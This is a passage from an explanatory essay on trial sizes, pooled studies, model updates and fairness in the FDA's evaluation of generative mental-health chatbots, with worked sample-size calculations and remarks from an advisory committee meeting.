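The figure of 3,000 comes from the rule of three, which assumes no failures. But a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure among 3,000 users. A company could instead plan for about 4,700 users and allow one failure. This would still rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, and the safer chatbot would pass about 92% of the time. The company has to choose the plan before the study begins so that it can't keep adding users until the results look good.

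For the rise from 1% to 2%, the calculation is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part measures how much the results would vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

If 20% of participants dropped out, researchers would need to enroll about 2,900 per group, or 5,800 in total. A trial designed to detect this doubling of serious events needs about 18 times as many people per group as one designed only to detect a two-point benefit.

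Several companies could share the work by using the same definitions of harm and pooling their results. Ten trials with 460 people each would provide the 4,600 needed before dropout. But the pooled result would describe generative chatbots on average, so it could mask the harm from one dangerous product among nine safe ones.

### What happens when the model changes?

A trial of this size could take more than a year, and the company might replace its model before the results came out. A supplier could also update or withdraw the foundation model, the general-purpose model that many chatbots run on.

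The FDA's discussion paper raises two ways to deal with such changes. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Chatbot makers could also describe planned changes in advance and retest each new version on the same benchmarks. They wouldn't need a new application for changes that stay within the approved plan.

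Limbic's study offers some support for this approach. The four foundation models it tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, differed in quality on their own but performed similarly inside Limbic's system. Checks and instructions can therefore make a product less dependent on one model. But models with similar average ratings could still fail in different ways in rare cases, and 227 sessions are too few to show whether they do.

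At the committee meeting, Jacobson suggested that developers keep testing their own products while the FDA audits the process. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly.

Requiring a new trial with thousands of people for every update would be unreasonable. A company could repeat the simulated conversations each time, have clinicians compare the old and new replies, and then give the new version to a randomly chosen share of users first. Popular products have enough users for a comparison between the two groups to detect fairly small changes. A new trial is necessary when the treatment itself changes. Areán similarly told the committee that any new therapeutic strategies should have separate trials.

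### Is this bar fair?

No scripted chatbot discussed here met this standard. Even the FDA-cleared prescription programs had smaller trials. A company with a generative product could fairly ask why it should have to do more.

The best reason to require more evidence from generative chatbots is that clinicians' review of a script ruled out many dangerous replies before anyone used the product, though it was no substitute for counting harms. A generative chatbot has no equivalent review, so its maker has to compensate with evidence from use. The evidence for scripted chatbots is also too weak to be a good precedent, and it would be better to ask for more from both.

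A stronger objection is that testing delays access to a product that might help people who lack consistent care. The FDA's briefing paper counts 57.8 million US adults with mental illness, many of whom don't get consistent treatment. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that digital tools help people most when they have no other care.

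But waiting doesn't keep them away from generative AI, because many will use a general-purpose assistant that its maker has never tested as therapy in a trial. A rule that makes specialized products very expensive to test could leave people with less suitable ones. Jacobson also argued against expecting perfection and compared chatbots to self-driving cars, which are judged against human drivers.

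This argument works only if the specialized product is safer or more helpful, and a therapy label doesn't guarantee that. The committee also worried that poorer patients might end up with chatbots while others see clinicians. A low standard of evidence would make that inequality worse, because the people with the fewest alternatives would bear most of the risk.

Suppose a chatbot meaningfully benefits 1,000 of every 10,000 users and seriously harms 10. Many people with no therapist might accept those odds, but few would if it helped 200 and seriously harmed 100. Without a decent trial, neither they nor the company can tell which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

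A fair standard would spread the cost of testing over time. Before a general release, a company that claims its chatbot relieves symptoms could complete the simulated conversations, supervise about 3,000 users, and run a trial with about 700 people per group, enough to detect a substantial rise in deterioration. It could then look for a doubling of serious events during a staggered release, when it would have far more users and some income to pay for the work. If the chatbot treats moderate or severe depression without a clinician, the larger trial should come before release.
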